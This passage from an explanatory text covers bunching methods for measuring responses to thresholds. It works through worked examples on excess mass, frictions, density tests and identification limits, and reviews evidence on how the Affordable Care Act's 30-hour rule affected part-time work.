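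At a notch, frictions leave some cases stranded above the threshold, so the formula needs another term. Let a be the share of cases that would have moved in the absence of frictions but did not:

B ≈ h₀ × (1 − a) × Δz

The dominated region makes it possible to estimate a. Nobody should want to be there, whatever their preferences, so Kleven and Waseem attribute any cases that remain to friction:

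a = observed cases in the dominated region ÷ counterfactual cases in the dominated region

The width of the dominated region is the loss from crossing the threshold divided by the net gain from each additional unit. For a tax, this is the jump in the tax bill divided by the share of each extra rupee that the taxpayer keeps. At the four upper Pakistani notches, the excess ranged from 1.7 to 5.5 times the height of the counterfactual, even though more than half of the self-employed in the dominated regions had not responded.

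Kleven and Waseem treat the resulting distance as a lower bound. The farther someone is from the threshold, the less they gain by moving to it, so the unresponsive share probably rises beyond the dominated region. Their upper bound is the distance from the threshold to the point where the observed counts rejoin the counterfactual. The most responsive people moved that far, which is at least as far as the average.

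A kink has no dominated region, so its data cannot be used to distinguish weak motives from strong frictions. A small pile-up could come from employers who care little about overtime or from employers who care a lot but cannot change their shifts.

### A worked example

Suppose that an auditor has the average weekly hours of workers at many employers, and that without the 30-hour rule every one-hour bin from 20 to 40 hours would contain 1,000 workers. The observed counts differ from 1,000 only near the threshold. Each bin includes its lower limit but not its upper one.

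| Average weekly hours | Counterfactual | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 29 | 1,000 | 1,150 | +150 |
| 29 to 30 | 1,000 | 1,650 | +650 |
| 30 to 31 | 1,000 | 450 | −550 |
| 31 to 32 | 1,000 | 750 | −250 |
| 32 to 33 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The excess mass is 150 + 650 = 800, which equals the missing mass of 550 + 250. Chance is unlikely to explain an excess this large. If workers' hours were independent, a bin with an expected count of 1,000 would typically vary by about 32, the square root of 1,000, and the total of two bins by about 45. An employer with a hundredth as many workers would show an excess of 8 against typical variation of 4 to 5, which is much less convincing.

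Now suppose that crossing the threshold costs the employer $40 a week per worker and that each additional hour of work brings in $20 more than it costs. These are rounder numbers than the restaurant's. The employer needs two extra hours to recover the $40, so the dominated region runs from 30 to 32 hours. It would have held 2,000 workers, and it still holds 450 + 750 = 1,200. The unresponsive share is therefore 1,200 ÷ 2,000, or 60 percent. The response distance follows:

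Δz = 800 ÷ (0.4 × 1,000) = 2 hours

Without the correction for friction, the answer would be 800 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8 hours. If the frictions disappeared, the same employers would move all 2,000 workers below the threshold instead of 800. Better scheduling software might have a similar effect.

The result of exactly two hours is less informative than it looks. All of the missing workers come from the dominated region, and in that case the formula always gives the width of the region, provided the masses balance. If another 100 workers had moved to just under 30 hours from the 32-to-33 bin, just above the region, the excess would be 900 and the response distance 2.25 hours. Employers would then be giving up some hours that were profitable by the auditor's figures, which would suggest that they had other reasons besides the penalty for staying under 30 hours, or that the auditor had underestimated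 the cost of crossing.

The calculation also assumes that friction is equally strong throughout the dominated region, but 45 percent of workers remain in the first hour and 75 percent in the second. This would be expected if rearranging a schedule costs the employer money, because moving a worker from 30.5 hours to just under 30 saves about $30 a week, while moving one from 31.5 hours saves only about $10. Kleven and Waseem suggest re-estimating the unresponsive share over a narrower range as a check, though their reason is that working more now may raise a person's future pay. Using only the first hour here gives a share of 45 percent and a response distance of 800 ÷ (0.55 × 1,000), or about 1.45 hours, which is shorter than the dominated region. The model does not allow this for anyone free of friction, so the auditor should conclude that the unresponsive share is not constant.

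A badly chosen window would also show up in these figures. Suppose the auditor overlooked the bin from 28 to 29 hours and began the window at 29. A flat line through the remaining 17 bins would sit at about 1,009 workers instead of 1,000. The excess would fall to 641 and the missing mass would rise to 818. Most of this mismatch comes from the 150 extra workers in the omitted bin.

### Density tests at a cutoff

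A simpler test checks only whether the density jumps at the threshold. McCrary introduced the best-known version in 2008, and Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma later developed one that does not require sorting the data into bins. Researchers use these tests mainly to check regression discontinuity studies, which compare people just above a cutoff with people just below it. Such comparisons are misleading if people can choose their side, and a jump in the density is a sign that they have.

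Both tests use observations close to the cutoff to estimate the density separately on each side, then compare the two estimates at the cutoff. The null hypothesis is that the density is continuous there. Unequal numbers of cases on the two sides are not enough to reject it. *Specification Checks*, part of an online guide to data analysis, includes an example with 100 random draws from a smooth bell curve. Although 66 fell below the cutoff and 34 above, the test showed no significant jump (p = 0.50), because the density was only sloping downward.

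In the worked example, the count drops 73 percent, from 1,650 in the last bin below 30 hours to 450 in the first bin above it. A density test on so many workers would almost certainly detect this. But the drop overstates the share of workers who moved. Only 40 percent of those who would have been between 30 and 32 hours moved below 30, and each of them affects the drop twice, by lowering the count above the threshold and raising the count below it. The auditor still needs a counterfactual to estimate that share or the response distance.

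Density tests can also miss bunching. At a kink, the pile-up may form a smooth hump centered on the threshold, as in Denmark, with about the same density on either side. A factory that aims for 90 units under a limit of 100 may leave no jump at 100. Movements in opposite directions can also cancel out, for instance if some managers cut workers to 29 hours while others raise workers to 30 so that they qualify for coverage. With few observations, the test may lack the power to detect a jump.

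A density test depends much less on the shape of the distribution far from the threshold than a polynomial fit does. It therefore suits cases where another threshold lies nearby, or where two reasonable polynomials give very different estimates of the excess. A cluster formed by a habit of using round numbers can still create a jump without any law, so auditors should also run the test at placebo thresholds.

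## The assumptions behind the estimate and how they fail

An auditor needs weaker assumptions to detect a response to a threshold than to measure its size. To detect a response, the auditor must assume that no similar pile-up would have formed at the same value without the law. To estimate the response distance, the auditor must also assume how many cases would otherwise have been just beyond the threshold, because no record shows this. The detection may therefore be sound even if the estimated distance is wrong, but evidence that the pile-up would have formed anyway undermines both.

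### The unseen part of the curve

The usual procedure assumes that the counterfactual distribution is smooth in the window around the threshold. Many smooth curves can fit the same data, so a large response with few potential movers near the threshold can look the same as a small response with many. Suppose a payroll shows 600 workers at exactly 40 hours and 200 in every one-hour interval on either side. Perhaps there would have been 200 workers in every interval without the overtime rule, and employers cut up to three hours from any week longer than 40. The 600 workers who would have been between 40 and 43 hours then stop at 40, and everyone above 43 works three hours less. But perhaps there would have been 600 workers between 40 and 41 hours and 200 in every other interval, and employers cut at most one hour. Those 600 then stop at 40, everyone above 41 works one hour less, and the payroll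 looks exactly the same.

Blomquist, Newey and colleagues proved in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (2020) that this problem arises at any single kink. The elasticity is roughly the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1 percent. In one illustration, elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 all produce the same distribution of incomes. Away from the kink, the observed incomes and an assumed elasticity together determine people's preferences. But everyone at the kink has the same income, so any distribution of their preferences that contains the right number of people fits the data, including a smooth one. With a higher elasticity, the people at the kink would have had a wider range of incomes without it, so fewer people per dollar of that range are enough to explain the bunching.

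Analysts get around this problem by assuming a shape for the distribution. Saez draws a straight line across the stretch, and Chetty and colleagues extend a polynomial. A common defense is that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so the choice of shape hardly matters at a small kink. Blomquist and colleagues reply that this is circular, because the length of the stretch depends on the elasticity the analyst is trying to estimate.

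Despite their theorem, a response can still be detected when the pile-up is a true spike. If people ignored the tax and their incomes varied continuously, practically nobody would be at exactly the kink, so a spike there proves some response. But real pile-ups usually spread over a range, and then the objection can apply to detection too. Blomquist and colleagues showed this with tax returns of American married couples from the 1960s, at the income where the tax rate rose from zero to an average of 16 percent. They estimated the elasticity by both usual methods, and also computed bounds by assuming only that the density of preferences inside the window stays between its values at the two edges.

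| Window on each side of the kink | Straight line | Polynomial | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 to 0.144 |
| $2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 to 0.385 |
| $3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 to 0.908 |
| $4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 to 1.516 |

With a window of $2,000 or more, the bounds include zero, so the data are compatible with no response at all. The wider windows are also more credible here, because Blomquist and colleagues judged by eye that the kink might still affect incomes more than $2,000 away, but not beyond $4,000. The number of taxpayers rose steeply with income in this range, so the distribution was much higher at one edge of a wide window than at the other, which made the bounds loose.

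### Limits on the shape

One response is to set an explicit limit on the slope of the hidden part of the curve. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2022) does this and computes every elasticity consistent with the limit. In the payroll example, suppose the number of workers per hour of the range can change by at most 50 from one hour to the next, and is 200 at both ends of the hidden stretch. If the curve rises as fast as allowed and then falls back, it covers 600 workers in about 2.6 hours. If it dips as fast as allowed and then recovers, it needs 4 hours. The response distance therefore lies between 2.6 and 4 hours. If the limit is 100, the lower bound falls only to 2.3 hours, but the upper bound disappears, because the curve can drop to zero and stay there for any distance.

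Bertanha and colleagues applied the method to the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US subsidy for low-income workers. For married self-employed people, the straight-line method gives an elasticity of 0.77. With a conservative limit on the slope, the lower bound is 0.48, and another of their methods, which accounts for taxpayers' personal characteristics, gives 0.55. By one standard formula, the best top tax rate would be 37 percent with an elasticity of 0.77 and 48 percent with an elasticity of 0.48. For unmarried self-employed people, the estimates changed little under different assumptions. Because no data can show which assumption is right, Bertanha and colleagues recommend routinely comparing all the available methods.

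Goff avoids choosing a number for the slope. His main restriction is bi-log-concavity. If F(h) is the share of workers with at most h hours, the logarithms of F(h) and of 1 − F(h) must both be concave, meaning that neither curve ever bends upward. This limits how fast the density f can change:

−f(h)² ÷ (1 − F(h)) ≤ f′(h) ≤ f(h)² ÷ F(h)

The density may therefore have a hump or a dip, but not a sudden spike or collapse. A simpler restriction, that the density does not rise beyond the threshold, suits thresholds in the upper tail of a distribution, where the density is usually falling. It gives a lower bound on the response but no upper bound. In the payroll example, the response would be at least three hours, because no hour beyond 40 could have held more than 200 workers.

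Analysts can partly test these restrictions on a reference distribution, such as incomes from before the threshold existed. Goff extracted the distributions from charts in 27 published bunching studies, about two-thirds of which included such a reference. Bi-log-concavity usually held. The violations, many of them small, occurred mainly for variables not measured in money. Working hours are such a variable, so an auditor should not take the restriction for granted.

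The polynomial method has another flaw at kinks. A kink also shifts down cases that are well above the window, so the counts there are not the counts that would occur without the kink. Goff points out that the usual fit ignores this shift. In an earlier version of the paper that Huang cites, Song (2024) corrects several weaknesses in how researchers apply the method and gets substantially different results with the data that Saez used.

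A better remedy is more information, such as a threshold that moves or a group the threshold does not affect. Lu and colleagues had both in their study of Chinese health insurance. They advise against claiming a single figure from one kink without such a comparison, and would report bounds instead.

The size of the pile-up is as ambiguous at a notch as at a kink, but a notch also creates a gap beyond the threshold. Bertanha and colleagues prove that the width of this gap, if it is empty, determines the elasticity, because its far end marks the person who is indifferent between moving to the threshold and staying put. Blomquist and colleagues accept the mathematics but doubt its practical value, because the result relies on one particular formula for people's preferences and real data seldom have an empty gap. For an auditor of the 30-hour rule, a partly filled gap is still evidence of a response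 but does not determine its size.

### Effects far from the threshold

The standard procedure also assumes that the law doesn't affect the number of cases outside the window, since those counts are used to fit the curve. This assumption can fail badly when the running variable grows over time. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, studied a Finnish payroll tax in force from 1973 to 2009. Firms paid a rate about 2.5 percentage points higher once their annual capital depreciation, the yearly loss in value of equipment and other assets, exceeded a threshold, last set at €50,500. The number of firms above the threshold was about 18 percent lower than it would have been without the notch, and the shortfall extended to firms with more than eight times the threshold amount.

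A firm that holds back this year starts next year smaller, so the missed growth accumulates. Suppose 10 percent of small firms would grow past a threshold each year and 10 percent of large firms would shrink back below it. In the long run, half of all firms would be large. If the threshold deters one in five of the firms that would have crossed, only 8 percent of small firms cross each year, and the share of large firms settles at 8 ÷ (8 + 10), or 44 percent. Some of the missing firms would have grown far beyond the threshold, so the shortfall extends well above it.

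To estimate the share of firms deterred, Jysmä and colleagues compared the growth of firms somewhat below the threshold with that of smaller firms still far from it. More firms in the nearer group stopped growing just short of €50,500 than the smaller firms' growth would predict, and the excess was 18.2 percent of those that would otherwise have crossed. Two comparison groups of even smaller firms gave 20.0 and 25.7 percent, so the figure depends somewhat on the choice of group. Better support comes from the years after the repeal. The actual distribution of firms in 2011 to 2013 closely matched the distribution without the notch that Jysmä and colleagues calculated using only data from 2005 to 2007.

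The Finnish firms bunched visibly below the threshold, so an ordinary test would have detected a response. But an analyst who fitted a curve to the counts above €50,500 would have treated the depleted counts as normal and missed most of the effect. The theory also implies that a threshold can slow growth without producing a sharp pile-up, so a small excess of firms below it does not show that the law had little effect.

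A simple comparison of firms above and below the line before and after the repeal shows almost no effect on employment, because it counts firms that had stayed small to avoid the tax as unaffected. After correcting for this, Jysmä and colleagues estimate that the notch had reduced the employment, capital and value added of the firms it affected by about 10 percent. The firms seem to have really grown less, since their audited accounts showed the same pattern as their tax records, and neither firms splitting up nor renting equipment explained it.

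This kind of distortion is more likely at the Affordable Care Act's threshold of 50 full-time employees than at its 30-hour weekly cutoff for full-time work, because a company's size this year depends heavily on its size last year, while an employer can change a worker's hours from one schedule to the next.

### Other reasons to be at the same value

A pile-up at 40 hours may come from the customary working week rather than from the law. The overtime rule's threshold and premium have also stayed the same for more than 80 years, so there is no recent change to compare. In the study of overtime pay, Goff found a way to use the payroll records to separate the effect of habit from that of the law.

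The records came from a large payroll processing company and covered 2016 and 2017. Goff kept hourly workers who were paid weekly, had varying hours and received overtime at some point, leaving 630,217 paychecks for 12,488 workers at 566 firms. These workers were more often male, earned less per hour and worked more overtime than typical hourly workers. Their hours changed by at least one hour between 70 percent of consecutive paychecks, while their wage changed between only 4 percent. This fits a model in which the employer sets the wage when hiring and then adjusts the hours each week. Surveys also suggest that employers usually control the schedule, since only 17 percent of American workers reported having some input into theirs.

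About 11.6 percent of the paychecks recorded exactly 40 hours of work. To find out how many of these the overtime rule explained, Goff used weeks in which workers took paid leave, which counts toward pay but not toward the overtime threshold. A worker who takes 8 hours of leave will work 32 hours if the employer is following the custom of a 40-hour paycheck, but may still work 40 hours and be paid for 48 if the employer is avoiding overtime. In weeks with paid leave, most of the cluster moved from 40 hours of work to other values, mainly 32, and only 2.7 percent of paychecks remained at exactly 40. Goff concludes that the law accounts for 2.7 of the 11.6 percentage points, about a quarter of the bunching, and that the other 8.9 points would exist anyway.

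The estimate assumes that weeks with leave can be used to count the workers whom the rule holds at 40 hours in ordinary weeks. The count may be too low, because someone who takes a day off is less likely to work close to 40 hours that week anyway. It could also be too high, for example if an employer pays out unused leave during an ordinary 40-hour week.

Goff's other method assumes that workers who work 40 hours by habit nearly always worked 40 the week before. About 6 percent of paychecks are for 40 hours and follow another 40-hour week, so habit can explain at most about 6 points of the bunching. This conflicts with the 8.9 points from the paid-leave method, so at least one of the two assumptions must be wrong. The table gives Goff's estimates under each method and under the extreme assumption that the law causes all of the bunching.

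| | All bunching due to the law | Habit estimated from repeated 40-hour weeks | Habit estimated from paid leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of paychecks that the law holds at 40 hours | 11.6% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| Average response among those paychecks, in hours | 2.61 to 3.05 | 1.32 to 1.44 | 0.64 to 0.67 |
| Average weekly reduction, directly affected workers, in hours | 1.83 to 2.62 | 0.97 to 1.45 | 0.48 to 0.74 |
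| Average weekly reduction, all workers in the sample, in hours | 1.03 to 1.47 | 0.49 to 0.73 | 0.23 to 0.35 |

The response in the second row is the difference between two hypothetical weeks in Goff's analysis: the one the employer would choose if every hour cost the ordinary wage, and the one it would choose if every hour cost the overtime rate. On the paid-leave method, the difference is about 40 minutes. The ranges come from Goff's assumption that both hypothetical distributions are bi-log-concave. A straight line would fit these data poorly, because 40 hours is probably near the peak of the distribution.

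In Goff's study, the estimate depends far more on the assumed amount of habitual bunching than on the assumed shape of the curve, so an auditor who checked only the polynomial would miss the more important assumption. When Goff uses the paid-leave method to fix the amount of habitual bunching, the shape restriction leaves a range of less than two minutes in the estimated response. Changing that amount changes the estimated response roughly fourfold.

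Goff prefers the paid-leave estimate, which is also the most cautious. It implies that employers are fairly reluctant to change hours to avoid overtime, with an elasticity of about −0.04, compared with as much as −0.19 if the law caused all of the bunching. A rough calculation from this estimate suggests that the rule creates about 700,000 jobs by spreading work over more people. The effect on hours was largest in real estate and wholesale trade, and only about six minutes a week in health care and in professional services.

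The raw spike at 40 hours proves little about gaming, but the part that stays at 40 hours of work when paid leave changes the total is much better evidence. An auditor of the health insurance rule cannot copy this method directly, because paid leave counts toward that rule's 30 hours. The auditor would need some other feature that shifts the legal threshold without shifting customary hours.

### Small incentives and few cases

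Habitual bunching also makes a small response harder to measure. Huang analyzes what happens as the incentive at a kink shrinks. Let d be the size of the incentive, θ the elasticity, and f the density of cases according to how far above the threshold they would have been, on a logarithmic scale. If a share γ of cases would be at the threshold anyway, the total share there is:

γ + (1 − γ) × (area under f from 0 to dθ)

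A smaller incentive shortens the stretch from which cases move, so fewer of them bunch. If the incentive is halved when γ is zero, an analyst needs about twice as many cases to estimate the elasticity with the same precision. When γ is large, the analyst needs about four times as many, because the habitual cases add random variation that does not shrink with the incentive. More data cannot remove the ambiguity about the curve's shape, but a smaller kink reduces it because the hidden stretch is shorter.

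The standard confidence interval can fail completely when bunchers are rare. For a share p̂ observed among n cases, the usual 95 percent interval is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

If nobody is at the threshold, p̂ is zero and so is its estimated standard error. The confidence interval then shrinks to the single value zero, which rules out any response at all. Suppose an audit would find two bunchers on average. It will find none about 13.5 percent of the time, and the interval will then exclude the true value. A 95 percent interval would therefore contain the true value at most 86.5 percent of the time.

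Huang's remedy uses exact binomial intervals, which contain the true shares that could plausibly have produced the observed count. If there are no bunchers among 1,000 workers, the interval for the share of bunchers runs from zero to about 0.37 percent. Huang then widens the range of possible elasticities to allow for the unknown shape of the curve. The method remains valid for very small counts, but its intervals can be wide, and the analyst must still set a limit on how irregular the curve may be.

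The proofs cover kinks but not notches, frictions or general rounding, and they assume that everyone can choose an exact value. They therefore apply more closely to overtime than to the 30-hour threshold. Huang tested the method only on simulated data. Still, the standard interval for a share shrinks to zero width when the count is zero, regardless of the law's form, so an auditor who finds nobody just under 30 hours at a small employer should report how large a response the data could have missed.

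### Rounded records

Rounding can create a false excess, hide a real one or move it to the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose an employer keeps many workers at 29.6 hours, and its payroll system exports hours rounded to the nearest whole number. The auditor will see a cluster at 30, on the costly side of the threshold, and may conclude that the employer is not avoiding the rule. If the system rounds down instead, those workers appear at 29, along with everyone else between 29 and 30. The cluster is then on the correct side, but the auditor can't see how close to the threshold it was.

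Statistical corrections for rounding work best when the rounding happens somewhere other than the threshold. *bunching examples*, a guide to software for this kind of analysis, describes a setting that controls for another cluster within the range of the estimate. An auditor could use it to remove a habitual cluster at 32 hours from an analysis of the 30-hour rule. If habit and the law both produce a cluster at 30, this setting cannot separate them, but an auditor can do so with a comparison group that rounds in the same way and does not face the threshold. Lu and colleagues recommend this approach because it bases the correction on observed behavior rather than on an assumption about how people round.

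Goff's more recent work also allows for pile-ups that rounding, measurement error or frictions have spread out. It extends the hidden stretch to cover the whole affected range, which makes the bounds wider. This is more cautious than the usual estimator, which Anagol and colleagues found can be biased when frictions scatter the cases. None of these methods can recover which side of the threshold a case fell on before rounding, so the auditor needs the original clock times to determine that.

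## The 30-hour rule in the Affordable Care Act

Congress wrote the 30-hour rule to get larger employers to insure their full-time staff. Economists disagree about how much employers have cut hours in response. The question is hard to settle partly because the law applies to a worker's average hours over several months, while most studies use a survey that asks people about their usual week.

### What the rule requires and costs

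For the law's 50-employee threshold, employers count full-time equivalents, with each full-time worker counting as one and part-time workers counting in proportion to their hours. Even and Macpherson (2016), in *The Affordable Care Act and the Growth of Involuntary Part-Time Employment*, give the example of an employer with 40 full-time workers and 60 others who average 10 hours a week each. The 60 part-timers work 600 hours a week, or 20 full-time equivalents, so the total is 60. Cutting one worker from 32 hours to 29 therefore hardly changes the employer's size, but it removes that worker from the group the employer must insure.

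An employer above the size limit avoids penalties by offering its full-time workers coverage that pays at least 60 percent of expected medical costs at an affordable premium. In 2016, affordable meant no more than 9.66 percent of family income. An employer that falls short can owe one of two penalties once a full-time worker buys subsidized insurance on a public exchange:

- If the employer offers coverage to fewer than 95 percent of its full-time workers, it pays for every full-time worker after the first 30. The annual amount per worker was $2,160 in 2016 and is $3,340 in 2026.
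- If it meets the 95 percent requirement but some workers' coverage is inadequate or too expensive, it pays only for the full-time workers who receive a subsidy. This amount was $3,240 in 2016 and is $5,010 in 2026. The total cannot exceed what the employer would have owed for offering no coverage.

A chain with 200 full-time workers and no health plan would owe 170 × $3,340, or $567,800, for 2026. If it moved 100 of them below 30 hours, it would save $334,000.

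Congress set the penalties to start in January 2014, but in July 2013 the Obama administration postponed them to 2015. In February 2014 it postponed them again, to 2016, for employers with 50 to 99 full-time equivalents. Larger employers had to offer coverage to only 70 percent of their full-time workers in 2015, and to 95 percent from 2016.

Enforcement has also been slow. The IRS did not send penalty letters for 2016 until late 2018, according to *The Employer Penalty, Voluntary Compliance, and the Size Distribution of Firms* (Mulligan, 2020). The Congressional Budget Office had projected $167 billion in net revenue from the mandate between 2016 and 2025, but a White House review from President Trump's first term found that collections were far lower. A law passed in December 2024 gives the IRS six years to pursue a penalty, starting with filings for the 2024 tax year, according to JD Supra's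 *New ACA-Related Laws Provide More Flexibility to Employers*. Employers who expect weak enforcement have less reason to cut hours, so estimates from the rule's first years may not hold today.

Cutting hours to avoid the penalties can be illegal. ADP Research Institute's *The Affordable Care Act and Economics of the Part-Time Workforce* cites section 510 of ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. That section forbids employers to discriminate against members of a benefit plan to keep them from benefits they may become entitled to. Whether a 29-hour schedule is lawful can therefore depend on the employer's motive, which a histogram of hours does not show.

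### Why weekly hours can hide the pile-up

An employer's look-back period, also called its measurement period, can last from 3 to 12 months. A worker who averages at least 30 hours a week during this period counts as full-time throughout a later stability period, even if their hours fall.

Suppose a worker alternates between 24 and 34 hours a week. Over a year this comes to (26 × 24) + (26 × 34) = 1,508 hours, or an average of 29 a week. The threshold for 52 weeks is 1,560 hours, so the worker is part-time under the law despite working more than 30 hours in half the weeks. If 1,000 people worked this way, half of them starting with the long week, data from any single week would show 500 people at 24 hours and 500 at 34, while yearly averages would show all 1,000 at 29.

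A manager can also wait and lower a worker's average late in the period. Someone who averages 31 hours a week for the first 40 weeks has worked 1,240 hours. To finish below 1,560, they must work fewer than 320 hours in the last 12 weeks, or under 26.7 a week. The time of year when hours drop would depend on when each employer's measurement period ends.

Employers need a larger safety margin when the measurement period is shorter. Suppose a restaurant aims for 29 hours a week, but weekly hours vary randomly with a standard deviation of 6. About 43 percent of single weeks will reach 30 hours. If the weeks are independent, the standard deviation of a 52-week average is 6 ÷ √52, or about 0.83 hours, and only about 11 percent of yearly averages will reach 30. About 27 percent of 13-week averages will. An employer with a 13-week period would have to aim for 28 hours to run the same risk as one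 that aims for 29 over a year. Employers with different measurement periods may therefore bunch at different values.

Most research on the rule uses the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households. Respondents report their usual weekly hours, and someone who alternates between 24 and 34 could reasonably give either number or something in between. People also tend to round to multiples of five, so a worker kept at 29 hours may report 30. The survey can show a broad move toward shorter hours but is poorly suited to finding a cluster at 29.

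### Comparing the country with Hawaii

The rule took effect nationwide, so there is no obvious group of unaffected states to use as a comparison. *Effects of the Affordable Care Act on Part-Time Employment* (Dillender, Heinrich and Houseman, 2022) uses Hawaii. A 1974 state law already required private employers there to insure anyone working more than 20 hours a week, and limited the worker's share of the premium to 1.5 percent of earnings. The federal rule was weaker, so it should have changed little in Hawaii.

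They used a difference-in-differences design to measure how part-time work changed in the rest of the country relative to Hawaii between 2003 and 2016, adjusting for workers' characteristics, their occupations and state unemployment. The design assumes that part-time work would have followed the same trend in both places without the federal rule, but it does not require Hawaii to resemble other states in other respects.

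The main estimates are for retail, accommodation and food services, where schedules are flexible and many workers were not offered insurance. The table shows how the share of workers with short hours changed after 2010, relative to Hawaii. Involuntary part-time workers are those who want full-time work but have short hours for economic reasons, such as slack demand. As a check, Dillender and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times, each time replacing Hawaii with another state or the District of Columbia.

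| Outcome | Retail, accommodation and food services (percentage points) | Placebo estimates larger than Hawaii's | All other industries (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 hours, any reason | +2.32 | 6 of 50 | −0.17 |
| 30 hours or fewer, any reason | +3.04 | 5 of 50 | −0.28 |
| Under 30 hours, involuntary | +1.82 | 3 of 50 | −0.09 |
| 30 hours or fewer, involuntary | +2.50 | 0 of 50 | −0.01 |

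The two involuntary estimates correspond to about 500,000 and 700,000 workers. The same economists had earlier estimated that 2.9 million people in these industries were at risk, meaning they averaged at least 30 hours at an employer with 50 or more employees but had no offer of coverage. By that count, employers moved 17 to 24 percent of these people into short-hours jobs that the workers did not want.

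Most of the increase was among people working 21 to 30 hours, and most of the decrease was among those working 31 to 40. The effect was also concentrated among low-wage workers, to whom the cost of insurance is hardest to pass on. The four estimates for workers earning less than $10 an hour ranged from 4.2 to 8.1 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for those earning more. There was no clear effect at firms with fewer than ten employees, which are exempt. The estimates for firms with at least 100 employees were increases of 1.5 and 2.6 points, but 24 and 16 percent of the placebo estimates, respectively, were larger, so the comparison by firm size is only suggestive.

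The timing is harder to explain, because the gap between Hawaii and the rest of the country opened in 2011, four years before any employer faced a penalty. Dillender and colleagues argue that employers prepared early because they did not know how the IRS would apply the rule. Many had also cut hours during the recession and could leave them low rather than raise them and cut them again. But the effect barely grew as the penalties approached. The effect on involuntary work under 30 hours was 1.38 points in 2010 to 2013 and 1.53 points in 2014 to 2016, and 9 of the 50 placebo estimates for the later period were larger.

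Some other change in Hawaii's shops and restaurants after 2010 could have produced the same gap. Adjusting for the size of the state's economy and of these industries within it did not reduce the estimates, which makes a local boom a less likely explanation. The result still depends on a single comparison state.

### Comparing occupations

Even and Macpherson avoided that problem by leaving Hawaii out and comparing occupations. Using data from before the recession, they calculated the share of workers in each occupation whom the mandate would affect, meaning those who worked at least 30 hours a week for an employer with 100 or more workers and had no health insurance through the job. This group made up 16.3 percent of workers without a college degree. The share was especially high among cashiers, kitchen workers and stock clerks.

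If the mandate led employers to cut hours, involuntary part-time work should have grown most in the occupations with the largest shares of affected workers, and by 2014 it had. For every 10 percentage points more of an occupation's workers who were affected, its involuntary part-time rate in 2015 had risen about 0.6 points more relative to the 1994–2015 average. The relationship was strongest in low-wage occupations, and voluntary part-time work showed no similar pattern. The mandate's estimated effect was about 200,000 additional involuntary part-time workers in 2013 and 700,000 in 2014, then flat or slightly lower in 2015. This timing fits the mandate better than a gap that opened in 2011 would, because hours worked in 2014 determined whom employers had to cover in 2015.

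The estimated total of 700,000 is less certain than the pattern across occupations. Multiplying the 2015 coefficient by the affected share and the number of workers (0.059 × 0.163 × 77.6 million) gives about 750,000, close to the published figure. This calculation assumes that, without the mandate, involuntary part-time work would have changed in every occupation as it would in one with no affected workers. Yet Even and Macpherson estimate that involuntary part-time work in this group was only 358,000 above the level that economic conditions and the makeup of the workforce would predict. If the mandate added 700,000, other factors must have reduced the number by about 340,000.

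The estimate also fell between versions, from about 1 million workers in an early draft that compared industries as well as occupations (Even and Macpherson, 2015) to about 700,000 in the published article (Even and Macpherson, 2019).

That figure is similar to the result from Hawaii, but it is weaker confirmation than it appears because the affected workers are in different industries in the two studies. According to Dillender and colleagues, only about 250,000 of the 700,000 were in retail, accommodation and food services. Their own estimate for those industries is at least twice as large, and they find no increase elsewhere.

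### Studies that found little change

Moriya, Selden and Simon (2016) used the same household survey and found no overall increase in part-time work. California Healthline's *Few Businesses Shifted Full-Time Workers to Part Time in Wake of ACA* reported that the chance of working 25 to 29 hours stayed about the same even after the mandate began, and that the chance of working 30 to 34 hours did not fall. Dillender and colleagues add that the study found some increase in part-time work among less educated workers, but that an existing trend made it hard to attribute this to the law.

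Mathur, Slavov and Strain (2016) came closer to a bunching test by comparing the number of people working 25 to 29 hours with the number working 31 to 35. The balance shifted somewhat toward the shorter hours after the law passed in March 2010, but it shifted no more among low-wage workers, or in the industries and occupations most exposed to the mandate, than among others. There was therefore little reason to attribute the change to the law. Later papers tend to cite the study as finding no effect, despite the overall shift. Even and Macpherson object that the study treats every year from 2010 as affected by the mandate, including years before most employers had a reason to act, which would dilute any effect.

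An increase in the share of people working just under 30 hours can come from people who used to work less. CEPR's *The Affordable Care Act and Part-Time Employment* (2015) examined the first half of 2013, when employers still expected the penalties to start in 2014. It found a small rise in the share working 25 to 29 hours, matched by a fall in the share working fewer than 25. Employers may have been giving part-time staff more hours as business recovered, but keeping them below 30. The survey shares alone are not enough to determine whether those workers would otherwise have reached 30 hours. If so, the law limited their hours even though nobody's hours fell.

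Some employers did limit workers' hours. The New Republic's *Obamacare and Part Time Workers* describes a leaked 2013 memo in which the clothing retailer Forever 21 reclassified some full-time staff, including cashiers, as part-time and capped them at 29.5 hours a week. BuzzFeed News reported an estimate by the journalist Ben Casselman that the law had probably led employers to cut or cap the hours of a few hundred thousand workers. Losses on that scale would be serious for the workers affected but would change national statistics only slightly.

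The largest payroll study came from ADP Research Institute, part of a large payroll company. It compared about 10 million hourly workers at employers with 50 or more employees in the third quarters of 2013 and 2014. Payroll records are more precise than survey answers, but the study made little use of that precision because it sorted workers into only three groups: under 30 hours a week, 30 to 34, and over 34. The share in each group hardly changed, although 38 percent of employers in a related survey had said they would adjust hours because of the law.

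The comparison could easily have missed a response. Some employers had already cut hours by the summer of 2013, so the baseline may include those cuts. The sample covered only people employed for three consecutive quarters, which excluded many new hires, even though it is easier to hire someone for 29 hours than to cut an existing worker's schedule. The under-30 group also combined people working 12 hours with people working 29, so a cluster just below the threshold would not be visible.

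### Why the findings conflict

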